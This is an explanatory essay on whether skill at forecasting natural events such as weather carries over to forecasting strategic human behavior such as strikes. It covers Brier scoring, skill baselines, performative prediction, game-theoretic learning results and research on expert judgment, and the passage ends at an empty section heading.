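# Whether skill at forecasting natural regularities transfers to forecasting strategic human behavior

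## What the question asks and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting means saying how likely an event is before anyone knows the outcome. Meteorologists, economists, intelligence analysts, gamblers and, increasingly, AI systems all do it. They forecast quite different kinds of events, and skill at forecasting one kind may or may not transfer to another.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tests forecasting by language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text. One of its questions is whether the average temperature at the weather station in Abbeville, in northern France, will be higher a week from now than it is today. A question about human behavior might be whether a union will strike on Monday, as it has threatened to do unless the employer raises its pay offer.

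Someone answering the Abbeville question can look up the station's records, see whether today is warm for the time of year and check a weather model. Their prediction won't affect the temperature. The strike, however, depends on people who are trying to predict each other's actions. The union's leaders want to know how far the employer will go, and the employer wants to know whether the union is bluffing. If a respected forecaster announces that a strike is 90% likely, the employer may avert it by improving the offer.

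The question is whether skill at forecasting natural regularities transfers to forecasting strategic human behavior. A natural regularity is a pattern in a process that does not react to being predicted. Strategic behavior means choices by people who consider what others will do, including what others predict.

### From weather to rivals

Many questions fall between the weather and the strike. According to *What can be forecast?*, a section of a forecasting textbook, an event's predictability depends on how well people understand its causes, how much data they have, and whether the forecast can affect the outcome. Physical processes such as temperature usually do well on all three.

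A lot of mass human behavior does too. The textbook's example is electricity demand, which depends mostly on temperature, with smaller effects from holidays and the economy. Millions of households decide when to turn on a heater, but hardly any do it to outwit the grid operator, and their individual choices average out, so the forecasts can be very accurate.

Averaging stops helping when only a few people are bargaining. One union leader's change of mind can decide the outcome, and last year's dispute is a poor guide to this year's. The situation is even more strategic when competitors profit from predicting the forecaster. Currency traders have plenty of data but understand the causes of exchange rates poorly, and when a trader spots a pattern, trading on it tends to eliminate it.

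A question's wording doesn't show where it falls in this range. Karger and colleagues generate many of their questions from templates, and the same template can be used to ask whether Abbeville will be warmer or whether a share price will be higher, even though these questions belong at opposite ends of the range.

### Three senses of transfer

"Transfer" covers three different claims, and evidence for one of them can be worthless for the others.

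Transfer across forecasters means that the people in a group who score best on weather questions, for example, also tend to score best on questions about strikes. This could happen even if nothing they know about weather helps them with strikes, because people who are careful, numerate and willing to spend an hour on a question might do well at everything.

Transfer across methods concerns whether a forecasting tool works for both kinds of question. A program that simulates the atmosphere doesn't transfer at all, because it has no input for the size of a strike fund. Looking up how often similar events happened in the past works for both, at least as a starting point.

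Transfer through training means that practice on one kind of question improves performance on the other. To test for it, a researcher has to measure how well forecasters predict strikes, train some of them on weather questions, and then measure everyone on strikes again. The result matters to AI developers because temperature records can supply thousands of practice questions that resolve within days, whereas threatened strikes are rare and take longer to resolve.

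### Who does the forecasting

Superforecasters are people whom researchers identified by their high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) describes those tournaments as geopolitical. Superforecasters have therefore shown skill at questions about governments and conflicts, which may or may not extend to forecasting temperatures.

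A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. When a contract that pays one dollar trades at 63 cents, observers usually read the price as a 63% probability. The price is a hard forecast to beat because anyone who knows better can profit by correcting it.

A forecasting agent is a language model that searches for evidence and then returns a probability. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) presents an agent that takes up to ten steps and keeps a running note of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. In one example, the agent forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, its probability began at 50%, fell to 5%, rose to 65% after it found the US president's executive order, and finished at 28% because the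 site's maps were static images that take years to update. The name did not appear in time. Four other runs missed the detail about the maps, and the average forecast across all five runs was 57%.

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, and to predict their actions from it. Nobody needs it for the Abbeville forecast, but it seems close to essential for the strike. Even so, a forecaster who knew only how often threatened strikes go ahead could forecast the strike with some accuracy.

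### The Brier score, the Brier Index and calibration

The standard score comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed averaging the squared differences between forecast probabilities and outcomes. In its modern form, with pᵢ for the probability and oᵢ for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not):

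Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible forecaster scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so the numbers in the 1950 paper are twice as large.) Here are five invented forecasts:

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
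| Warmer next week | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Strike goes ahead | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Bill passes this month | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Incumbent loses | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The errors add up to 0.51, so the Brier score is 0.51 / 5 = 0.102. Most of that comes from one miss, the warmer week.

Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. Reporting a probability f gives an expected penalty of 0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3f², which is lowest at f = 0.7. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the squared score with unjustified zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, its expected value would be 0.7 − 0.4f, and the forecaster would do best to report 100%.

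Squared probabilities are hard to interpret, however, which is why Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

The five forecasts above score 100 × (1 − √0.102), or about 68. Always saying 50% scores 50, and perfect forecasts score 100. The index is not the percentage of correct answers. As Kučinskas and colleagues point out, a forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side every time but scores 51. Because of the square root, the index rewards exaggeration on a single question, but this hardly matters over the hundreds of questions in a typical benchmark.

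Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance should occur. Five forecasts are far too few to check this. Brier had 85 rain forecasts. When the forecaster gave a probability of 80% or more, it rained only half the time, and when the forecaster gave less than 20%, it rained 7% of the time. This forecaster could tell wetter days from drier ones but was much too confident about rain. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every morning will be well calibrated, but the forecasts won't distinguish wetter days from drier ones.

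### An easy field flatters everyone

If an event happens a fraction p of the time, a forecaster who always answers p gets a Brier score of p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for an event that happens half the time, and about 0.01, or a Brier Index of 90, for one that happens 1% of the time. A forecaster can therefore score well on a rare event just by noticing that it is rare. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists under the World Meteorological Organization, warns about this and gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but of little use.

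Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six older language models 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no access to search. On the questions that settled from mid-2025 onward, the four Claude models from Anthropic scored between 0.123 and 0.166 on weather and between 0.195 and 0.208 on sports. These scores can't show whether the models understand weather better than sports, because the paper compares the models with a base rate for all the categories together, not one for each category. If only one weather question in seven came out "yes", a constant forecast of 14% would score 0.122 on weather, better than all four models.

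The remedy is to measure skill over a baseline:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative number is worse than the baseline. Weather scientists usually use either the long-run average or "persistence", the assumption that nothing will change, as the baseline. In the study by Li and colleagues, forecasting the overall base rate every time scored 0.216 and the Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192, so their skill was only 11% to 15%. Their skill would be about twice as high if the baseline were a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25.

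A forecaster can have a better Brier score in one domain but more skill in another. Suppose a forecaster scores 0.045 predicting frosts in a mild town where frost comes on 5% of nights, and 0.15 predicting whether threatened strikes will go ahead, as half of them do. The frost score is more than three times as good, but the baseline for frost is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the skill is 1 − 0.045/0.0475, or about 5%. For strikes, the baseline is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the skill is 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 40%.

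The other case is real. Murphy reports results for Grok 4.20, a language model from the company xAI, on prediction-market questions and on questions generated from data series. Its Brier Index was 79.5 on the market questions and 61.4 on the data questions. Murphy's baseline involved no AI: it used the market price for market questions and historical frequencies for data questions, and it got 81.4 and 56.7. Converting back to Brier scores gives this:

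| Questions | Grok's Brier score | Baseline's Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.042 | 0.035 | −21% |
| Data series | 0.149 | 0.187 | +21% |

The shortfall on market questions is small enough to be chance, while the advantage on data questions is not. This doesn't show that Grok is better with data than with people, because the two skill scores use different baselines. The market price already reflects the judgment of everyone who traded, and Grok saw it before answering. The historical frequency used for data questions is much easier to beat. If market questions were also scored against a base rate, Grok's skill on them would almost certainly be large and positive.

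A baseline can also be too crude. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where the weather is random from day to day, so the best possible forecast is each island's own long-run odds. If the temperature goes above zero on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other, quoting those odds scores about 0.134. If the islands are pooled, the event happens on half of all days, so the baseline score becomes 0.25 and the forecasts appear to have 46% skill, even though they use nothing beyond the long-run odds. Scoring weather, elections and share prices together against one overall base rate risks the same illusion. Hamill and Juras recommend analyzing each climate separately.

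Scores also depend on when a forecast is made. An event can be uncertain a week ahead and almost certain an hour before it happens, so a late forecast can score well without much skill. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of language models on live market questions, therefore uses the market price at the time of each forecast as the baseline and leaves out forecasts from the last three hours.

Comparing two forecasters within one field is much simpler, provided they answer the same questions. Murphy estimates that differences in question difficulty account for 62% of the variation in scores, and a shared set of questions keeps those differences from distorting the comparison. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that when forecasters pick their own questions, their average scores partly reflect those choices. A fair test of transfer across forecasters would therefore give everyone the same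 weather questions and the same strike questions, then check whether the two rankings agree.

A test of transfer also needs many questions. In the data from Li and colleagues, two versions of Claude Opus scored almost the same on 115 weather questions, at 0.123 and 0.129. On geopolitics the newer version did worse, scoring 0.229 to the older one's 0.102. But there were only 34 geopolitical questions, and about five confident misses would account for the whole gap, so the result is not strong evidence that skill at forecasting weather fails to predict skill at forecasting politics.

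## How prediction changes when people respond to forecasts and to each other

A strike forecast that leads the employer to avert the strike is self-defeating, because people's reaction to it makes it false. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, meaning that people's reaction makes it true. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will run out of cash, depositors who believe it withdraw their money, and the bank may run out of cash for that reason alone.

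Keeping the forecast secret removes this problem, but the union and the employer will still each change plans after seeing what the other does. Economists and mathematicians have studied both problems for about a century, and their results show fairly precisely what a forecaster needs to know to predict people but not to predict temperatures.

### Can a public forecast be correct?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the debate that followed. A forecaster could try to allow for the public's reaction, but the public would then react to the revised forecast, which would need revising again, apparently without end.

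In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a public forecast can be correct even when people respond to it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes their idea as p = R(P), where P is the published forecast, p is the outcome, and R describes how people respond. The forecast is correct when R(P) = P, and mathematicians call such a value of P a fixed point.

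Suppose that a candidate's vote share v depends on the published forecast f of that share:

v = 0.32 + 0.4f

Some voters like to back a winner, so each extra point in the forecast adds 0.4 points to the vote. If a pollster publishes 50%, the candidate gets 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 52%. If the pollster corrects the forecast to 52%, the result becomes 52.8%, and publishing 52.8% leads to 53.1%. Each correction is 0.4 times the size of the previous one, so the forecasts settle at about 53.3%. A pollster who knows the formula can skip the corrections and solve f = 0.32 + 0.4f, which gives f ≈ 0.533.

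The proofs work even if R isn't a straight line, as long as it is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, and bounded, meaning that the outcome stays within fixed limits. A vote-share forecast of 0% can't be too high and one of 100% can't be too low, so as the forecast rises smoothly from 0% to 100%, it must equal the outcome at some point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both 1954 papers used, gives the same conclusion for several quantities that affect one another.

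Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster would have to know R to find it, including how far people believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera points out. If voters gave the forecast half as much weight, so that v = 0.32 + 0.2f, the only correct public forecast would be 40%, and the candidate would lose a two-way race. Nobody can look up that weight, and researchers disagree about how strongly polls affect voters. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note this disagreement about both the bandwagon effect, in which polls push voters toward the leader, and the underdog effect, in which polls push them toward whoever is behind.

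Publishing a forecast, observing the result and correcting the forecast doesn't always work either. Suppose voters favor the underdog so strongly that a published forecast f near one half produces a vote share of v = 1.1 − 1.2f. The correct public forecast is 50%. But a pollster who starts at 52% sees a result of 47.6%, publishes that as the next forecast, and then sees 52.9%. Each correction moves the forecast further from 50%.

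Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Jordan found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Whether a forecast defeats or fulfills itself depends on how people respond to it. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers are hermits when they avoid a road because they expect everyone else to take it, so a forecast of a traffic jam may clear the road. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone in a group is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can exist even if nobody could have made a correct private one. The depositors could have either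 withdrawn their money or left it in the bank, and the announcement determines which they do, so the forecaster needs credibility more than insight.

### Responses that jump

Continuity is a strong assumption because people often act on thresholds. Suppose that the employer improves the offer only if a respected forecast puts the chance of a strike above 50%. The chance of a strike is 20% with the better offer and 70% without it. If the published forecast is 50% or lower, the employer does nothing and the chance is 70%. If the forecast is above 50%, the employer improves the offer and the chance falls to 20%, so no published forecast can be correct.

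Perdomo gives a similar example and a partial solution, which is to randomize the forecast. In the strike example, the forecaster could announce 50% on six occasions out of ten and 51% on the other four. Strikes would go ahead 70% of the time after an announcement of 50% and 20% of the time after an announcement of 51%, which is 50% of the time overall (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%). The average forecast would be 50.4%. The forecasts would be almost exactly right on average but close to useless, because each would be at least 20 percentage points away from the strike rate that followed it.

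Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find a randomized rule of this kind efficiently, however people respond to forecasts. In each round, the forecaster publishes a probability, sees what happens, and then looks for a new probability around which the past errors cancel out. These algorithms keep the accumulated bias small even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. After many rounds, the forecaster picks one of the earlier rules at random for each new case. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

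This answers Morgenstern only when the forecaster has many similar cases and people keep responding in the same way throughout. A hospital that predicts heart disease for thousands of patients may meet those conditions, but someone forecasting one national election or one strike does not, because they get only one round.

### Models that retrain on outcomes they have changed

Machine-learning practitioners usually handle a changing world by retraining their models on new data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked what happens when the model itself causes the data to change. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

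Let θ stand for a model's settings, and let D(θ) be the distribution of outcomes that follows once people have responded to the model's predictions. The performative risk is the model's average error on the outcomes that it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), with outcomes z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other settings would better fit the outcomes it brings about. Retraining on those outcomes then leaves it unchanged. The 53.3% forecast in the election example is stable in this sense.

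Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if

ε < γ/β

ε measures how far the outcomes shift when the model changes by one unit, γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data change. For squared error γ/β is 1, so the condition is that the outcome moves by less than the forecast does. Retraining converges in the bandwagon election, where ε = 0.4, but not in the underdog election, where ε = 1.2. For temperatures ε is zero, so retraining only serves to learn from more data.

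Later work loosened these conditions. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, assume that outcomes depend on the model's predictions rather than its internal settings, which suits neural networks better. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a version of retraining with a penalty that prevents large changes from one model to the next. The underdog election shows why smaller changes help. If the pollster moves only halfway from the last forecast to the last result, the forecasts go from 52% to 49.8% and then to 50.0%.

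Convergence doesn't make a forecast good, though. Suppose that depositors react so strongly to a published probability p of a bank run that the actual probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. The expected Brier scores are:

| Published forecast | Actual probability of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

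Retraining converges to 50%, the only forecast that matches the actual probability, but that forecast has the worst score in the table. The two forecasts with the best scores are each ten points off. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which this happens whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. The bank run, with ε = 0.8, falls in that range.

A good Brier score is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge when people respond to the forecast. A weather forecaster can improve their expected score only by knowing more about the weather. In the bank example, a forecaster can improve it by announcing an extreme probability that the depositors' response then makes nearly true. Rewarding the forecaster for the score would give them an incentive to do this.

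### When policy changes, old patterns can break

A pattern in people's behavior can disappear even if they never read a forecast. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past economic data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people's plans depend partly on the policy they expect. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

The standard example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose inflation has averaged 2% for years, everyone expects 2%, and unemployment has been lower in the occasional year when inflation reached 4%. A statistician could measure that relationship accurately and use it to forecast next year's unemployment. A government might decide to keep inflation at 4%, hoping to lower unemployment permanently. But if unemployment fell in those years because the inflation was a surprise, the benefit will fade as workers and firms come to expect 4%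 and set wages and prices accordingly.

The statistician analyzed the data correctly. The relationship was real and would have kept producing good forecasts if the government had left its policy alone. Judging a forecasting method by its record can therefore mislead, because the record comes from the old policy. Patterns that don't depend on what people expect of the government should survive a policy change, and most patterns should hold as long as the policy stays the same.

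For a forecaster of strikes, the equivalent of a new policy might be a law that lets employers hire replacement workers. The historical share of threatened strikes that went ahead is based on unions that didn't face that law.

### Opponents who randomize

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. One wins if the coins match, and the other if they differ. A player who shows heads more than half the time gives the opponent an advantage, so both do best to choose at random with equal odds. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by switching alone.

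Suppose that someone has to forecast whether such a player will show heads. A forecast of f has an expected Brier score of

0.5(1 − f)² + 0.5f² = 0.25 + (f − 0.5)²

which is never below 0.25. Saying 80% every time scores 0.34. A lucky streak can beat 0.25 for a while, but no skill can, and perfect knowledge of the opponent's psychology would only confirm that the right forecast is 50%.

A poor score at forecasting strategic behavior isn't always evidence of a poor understanding of people, since there may have been nothing more to know. But this limit applies only to opponents who randomize evenly. Someone who avoids showing heads three times in a row because it doesn't look random is partly predictable, and experiments on people and language models in games like this one can measure how predictable they are.

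### Guessing what others will guess

A different game shows why a forecaster can go wrong by overestimating how clever people are. Each player in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins.

Players who give the game no thought might pick any number, and their guesses would average 50. A player who expects this should pick two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33.3 should pick 22.2, and the next steps are 14.8 and 9.9. Level-k reasoning models players who think this way. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the others, and a level-k player responds best to players one level below. In this game a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

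The guesses shrink toward 0, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Ruling out guesses that are too high also leads to 0. The average can't be above 100, so no guess above 66.7 makes sense. If nobody guesses above 66.7, no guess above 44.4 makes sense, and so on down to 0. Perfectly rational players who all knew that the others were perfectly rational would all pick 0.

In a game where players guess a number from 0 to 100 and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins, anyone who picks 0 against real people will probably lose. Suppose that out of 100 players, 20 guess 50, 40 guess 33, 30 guess 22 and 10 guess 0. The average is 29.8, two thirds of it is 19.9, and the players who guessed 22 win. The ten who guessed 0 would have been right if everyone else had reasoned as far as they did. In experiments that the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, first guesses averaged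 about 37, and they fell as the same people played more rounds.

The forecaster therefore does best by predicting how many steps of reasoning these particular people will take. Theory of mind may help, and so may a record of earlier groups' guesses, which the forecaster can use like a temperature record. The record becomes less useful if the players have seen it too, because each will then want to guess a little lower than the last group did.

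### Learning to predict someone who is learning about you

People usually learn how others think through experience. This is difficult even for a careful player who faces the same opponent over many rounds, because the opponent is also learning and changes behavior as a result.

The most hopeful result is from 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs and see everything the others do. Each player starts with a probability for each strategy the others might be using, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as they watch, and makes the best response to those beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player starts with some probability, however small, on the strategies the others are really using, then all of them learn to predict each other, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. They called this starting condition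 a grain of truth.

A player can learn an opponent's strategy even after giving it a very small initial probability. For example, a player might give a 1 in 1,000 chance to "the opponent always shows heads" and otherwise believe that the opponent is tossing a fair coin. Ten heads in a row raise the probability of "always heads" to about 51%, and twenty raise it to 99.9%.

But the result doesn't imply that real players have a grain of truth, and without one they may never learn. It also covers only what happens in actual play. An employer could learn to predict perfectly that a union won't strike under the current contract without learning what the union would do after a pay cut.

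It is hard to ensure that each player gives some probability to the opponent's actual strategy (a "grain of truth"), because a player's best response is often more complicated than any strategy the opponent has considered. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of strategies that meets this condition. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect (betray the other player). Every strategy in the set has the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever", and the best response to any mixture of these strategies has the same form. If the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the set.

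Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this problem is widespread. In one example, two people play matching pennies repeatedly, and each believes the other is either always showing heads, always showing tails, or tossing a fair coin. Each could learn to predict any of these three strategies. But the sensible response to these beliefs is to watch the opponent's first move and then play the best reply to it in every later round, which isn't one of the three.

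Suppose both players do this and both show heads in the first round. The player who wants to match keeps showing heads, while the player who wants to differ switches to tails and wins every later round. The loser has seen one head followed by only tails, which rules out "always heads" and "always tails". The loser is therefore certain that the opponent is tossing a fair coin and sees no reason to change, however long the run of tails becomes.

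Nachbar's theorem applies to sets of strategies that are symmetric across players and actions. In matching pennies, for example, if a strategy is in the set, so is the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. If a strategy that randomizes is in the set, so is a simpler one that doesn't. For matching pennies and many other games, no beliefs allow both players to learn to predict every strategy in the set and also to find a best response within it. For a wider class of games, in which no player has an action that is always at least as good as the others, the theorem also assumes that players care little about the future.

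Adding more strategies to the set doesn't help, because the best responses become more complicated too. Including every possible strategy makes prediction impossible. Nachbar explains that any forecasting rule can face an opponent who shows heads whenever the rule gives heads a probability of 50% or less, and tails otherwise. The rule is then off by at least 50 percentage points every time, so its Brier score is never below 0.25, which is the score for always forecasting 50%.

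Nachbar claims only that failure is possible, not that it is likely. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that players need to be able to learn only the strategies a sensible opponent would play, not every strategy in the set. Under that weaker requirement, rational players can learn to reach equilibrium in an important class of games, including coordination games, where everyone gains by making matching choices. The objection seems right to the extent that many real negotiations are partly about coordination, but it applies less to pure conflict.

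*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) reached a stronger conclusion by assuming that players don't know each other's payoffs. In its version of matching pennies, the prizes are snacks and drinks, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one. If one player is certain to show heads, an opponent who predicts well will expect it and respond with certainty, which makes the first player want to switch. So both can predict well only if at least one of them is randomizing.

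A perfectly rational player, however, randomizes only when both choices are exactly equally attractive. Suppose player B thinks player A will show heads with probability 0.127. B will randomize only if B's payoffs from the four outcomes, weighted by 0.127 and 0.873, give both choices the same expected value. If payoffs can take any value in a range, the chance of this is zero. The full proof is much harder because players who care about the future can use elaborate conditional strategies, but the conclusion still holds. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium.

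Foster and Young's main theorem applies to two-player games of pure conflict in which every equilibrium involves randomizing over all the actions. It assumes that the payoffs vary slightly and continuously, that each player is perfectly rational, and that the players learn only from what they see each other do. Under these conditions, the theorem holds whatever the players believe and however they learn. "Never learns" here means that the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the true ones doesn't shrink to zero. According to the published abstract, the forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", so they could still be good on many other occasions.

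Real people break several of these assumptions. They aren't perfectly rational, and they may choose more or less at random between options they like about equally. They also talk, so an employer can learn from a union's explanation of what it wants as well as from its past strikes. Foster and Young's result is best taken as a warning about one argument, that intelligent opponents are bound to understand each other if they interact for long enough.

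### Programs that predict each other

The same difficulty is sharper for computer programs. One program can predict another by running a copy of it, but if the second is also running a copy of the first, neither will finish. No procedure can predict every program, because someone could write a program that uses the procedure to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability above p?" The oracle must answer correctly when the probability is above or below p, but may answer at random when it is exactly p. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs whichever the oracle reports as less likely. If the oracle answers at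 random with equal odds, the program outputs each number half the time, without contradiction. Randomizing solves the problem here as it did for the strike forecaster who had no correct number to publish.

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. The set contains every strategy an ordinary program could carry out, as well as the best responses of Bayesian players who give some probability to everything in the set. They found that a grain of truth does not guarantee good play when the players don't know what game they are in, because a player may start out nearly convinced that it will lose all future rewards if it departs from its routine. In their example, one player repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always plays heads. Neither ever experiments, although both could do better.

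Their remedy was Thompson sampling. The player picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the player experiment enough to learn. If all players do this, each becomes increasingly likely to play something very close to a best response to the others.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) report that the 2016 paper, which two of them co-wrote, had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply one and explain why the earlier impossibility theorems don't apply. Nachbar assumed that every randomizing strategy in the set comes with a simpler one that doesn't randomize, which isn't true of Wyeth and colleagues' set. Foster and Young assumed that payoffs vary continuously,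 so exact ties never happen. Wyeth and colleagues allow only a countable list of possibilities, and the oracle's answers can make heads and tails exactly equally attractive.

The two sides don't contradict each other, but they disagree about which assumptions are reasonable. Exact ties are a strong assumption for people whose tastes differ slightly. The positive result also depends on every player using the same oracle. A real program can approximate that oracle as closely as desired if it runs long enough, but nobody can tell at any given moment how close it has come. The theorem also puts no limit on how many rounds the learning takes. It shows that mutual prediction is logically possible, but it doesn't show that two negotiators or two AI systems will achieve it.

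### Where strategic behavior is still predictable

All these theorems about learning concern the players. An outside observer whose forecasts don't reach the players has an easier job, as Foster and Young point out. Suppose two people play matching pennies using fictitious play, a simple learning rule in which each player assumes the opponent will keep choosing heads as often as in the past, and responds accordingly. They never learn to predict each other, but over time each shows heads about half the time, and an observer can forecast that frequency very well. In some more complicated games, Nachbar notes, fictitious play runs in cycles that are obvious to an outside analyst but that the players don't notice.

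Fixed procedures also help forecasters. If the law requires a ballot and two weeks' notice before a strike, and the union hasn't held a ballot, a forecaster can tell from the rules that there will be no lawful strike on Monday, whatever the two sides think of each other.

When incentives are stable and one action is best for a person whatever others do, a forecaster doesn't need to work out what that person thinks others will do. A union whose members can't afford to lose a week's pay will probably accept most offers, and a forecaster who knows how much is in the strike fund may do better than one who has studied the union leader's character. The forecast fails if the incentives change, for instance if a larger union offers to cover the lost pay.

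Large numbers of people can make forecasting easier because individual quirks cancel out, as they do in electricity demand. One driver's choice of route is hard to guess, but the share of drivers who take the bridge each morning can be nearly constant, partly because some go another way when it is crowded. Financial markets have many participants too, but when traders find a pattern, they tend to remove it by trading on it. Quirks cancel out only if people don't copy each other. A thousand depositors watching the same bank queue can all join it on the same morning, so a forecaster who treats their decisions as independent will badly underestimate the chance of a run.

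## Whether human forecasting skill carries over between fields

In theory, people can sometimes forecast each other well, but the theory doesn't show whether those who do would also be good at forecasting the weather. Comparing professions is one way to approach that question. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that psychologists disagreed about how good experts are because they had studied experts in different fields. Decision-making researchers had mostly studied experts on human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while researchers on thinking had mostly studied experts on more stable subjects, such as physicists.

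In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) repeat Shanteau's two lists of professions. Those with real expertise included livestock judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, insurance analysts and chess masters. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience.

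Almost everyone on the second list has to predict what people will do. But chess masters are on the first list, and their opponents try to anticipate every move, so people can develop expertise even against strategic opponents.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists because they are good at some parts of their job and bad at others. Auditors, for example, may be much better with "hard" data, such as the money customers owe, than with signs of fraud. Unlike an unpaid bill, fraud involves someone trying to deceive the auditor. This suggests that skill with records may not carry over to dealing with adversaries, but the example comes from a remark Shanteau made to Kahneman and Klein, without figures.

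### Two conditions for skill

Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman expected to disagree about intuition, since Klein had spent much of his career studying how people such as fire commanders make good decisions quickly and Kahneman was known for showing how intuition goes wrong. But they agreed that intuition is trustworthy only when the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

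Some nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. They could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers identified the cues the nurses were using, some of which were missing from the medical literature. Someone picking stocks from public information fails the first condition, because prices should already reflect that information.

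Feedback alone isn't enough to correct overconfidence. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as confident about the next candidate.

Feedback can even mislead forecasters when their forecasts lead them to cause the outcome. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. His apparent success could only have made him more confident. Similarly, an employer who withdraws an offer because "the union will strike anyway" could provoke a strike and conclude that the forecast was right.

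### Weather forecasters and political experts

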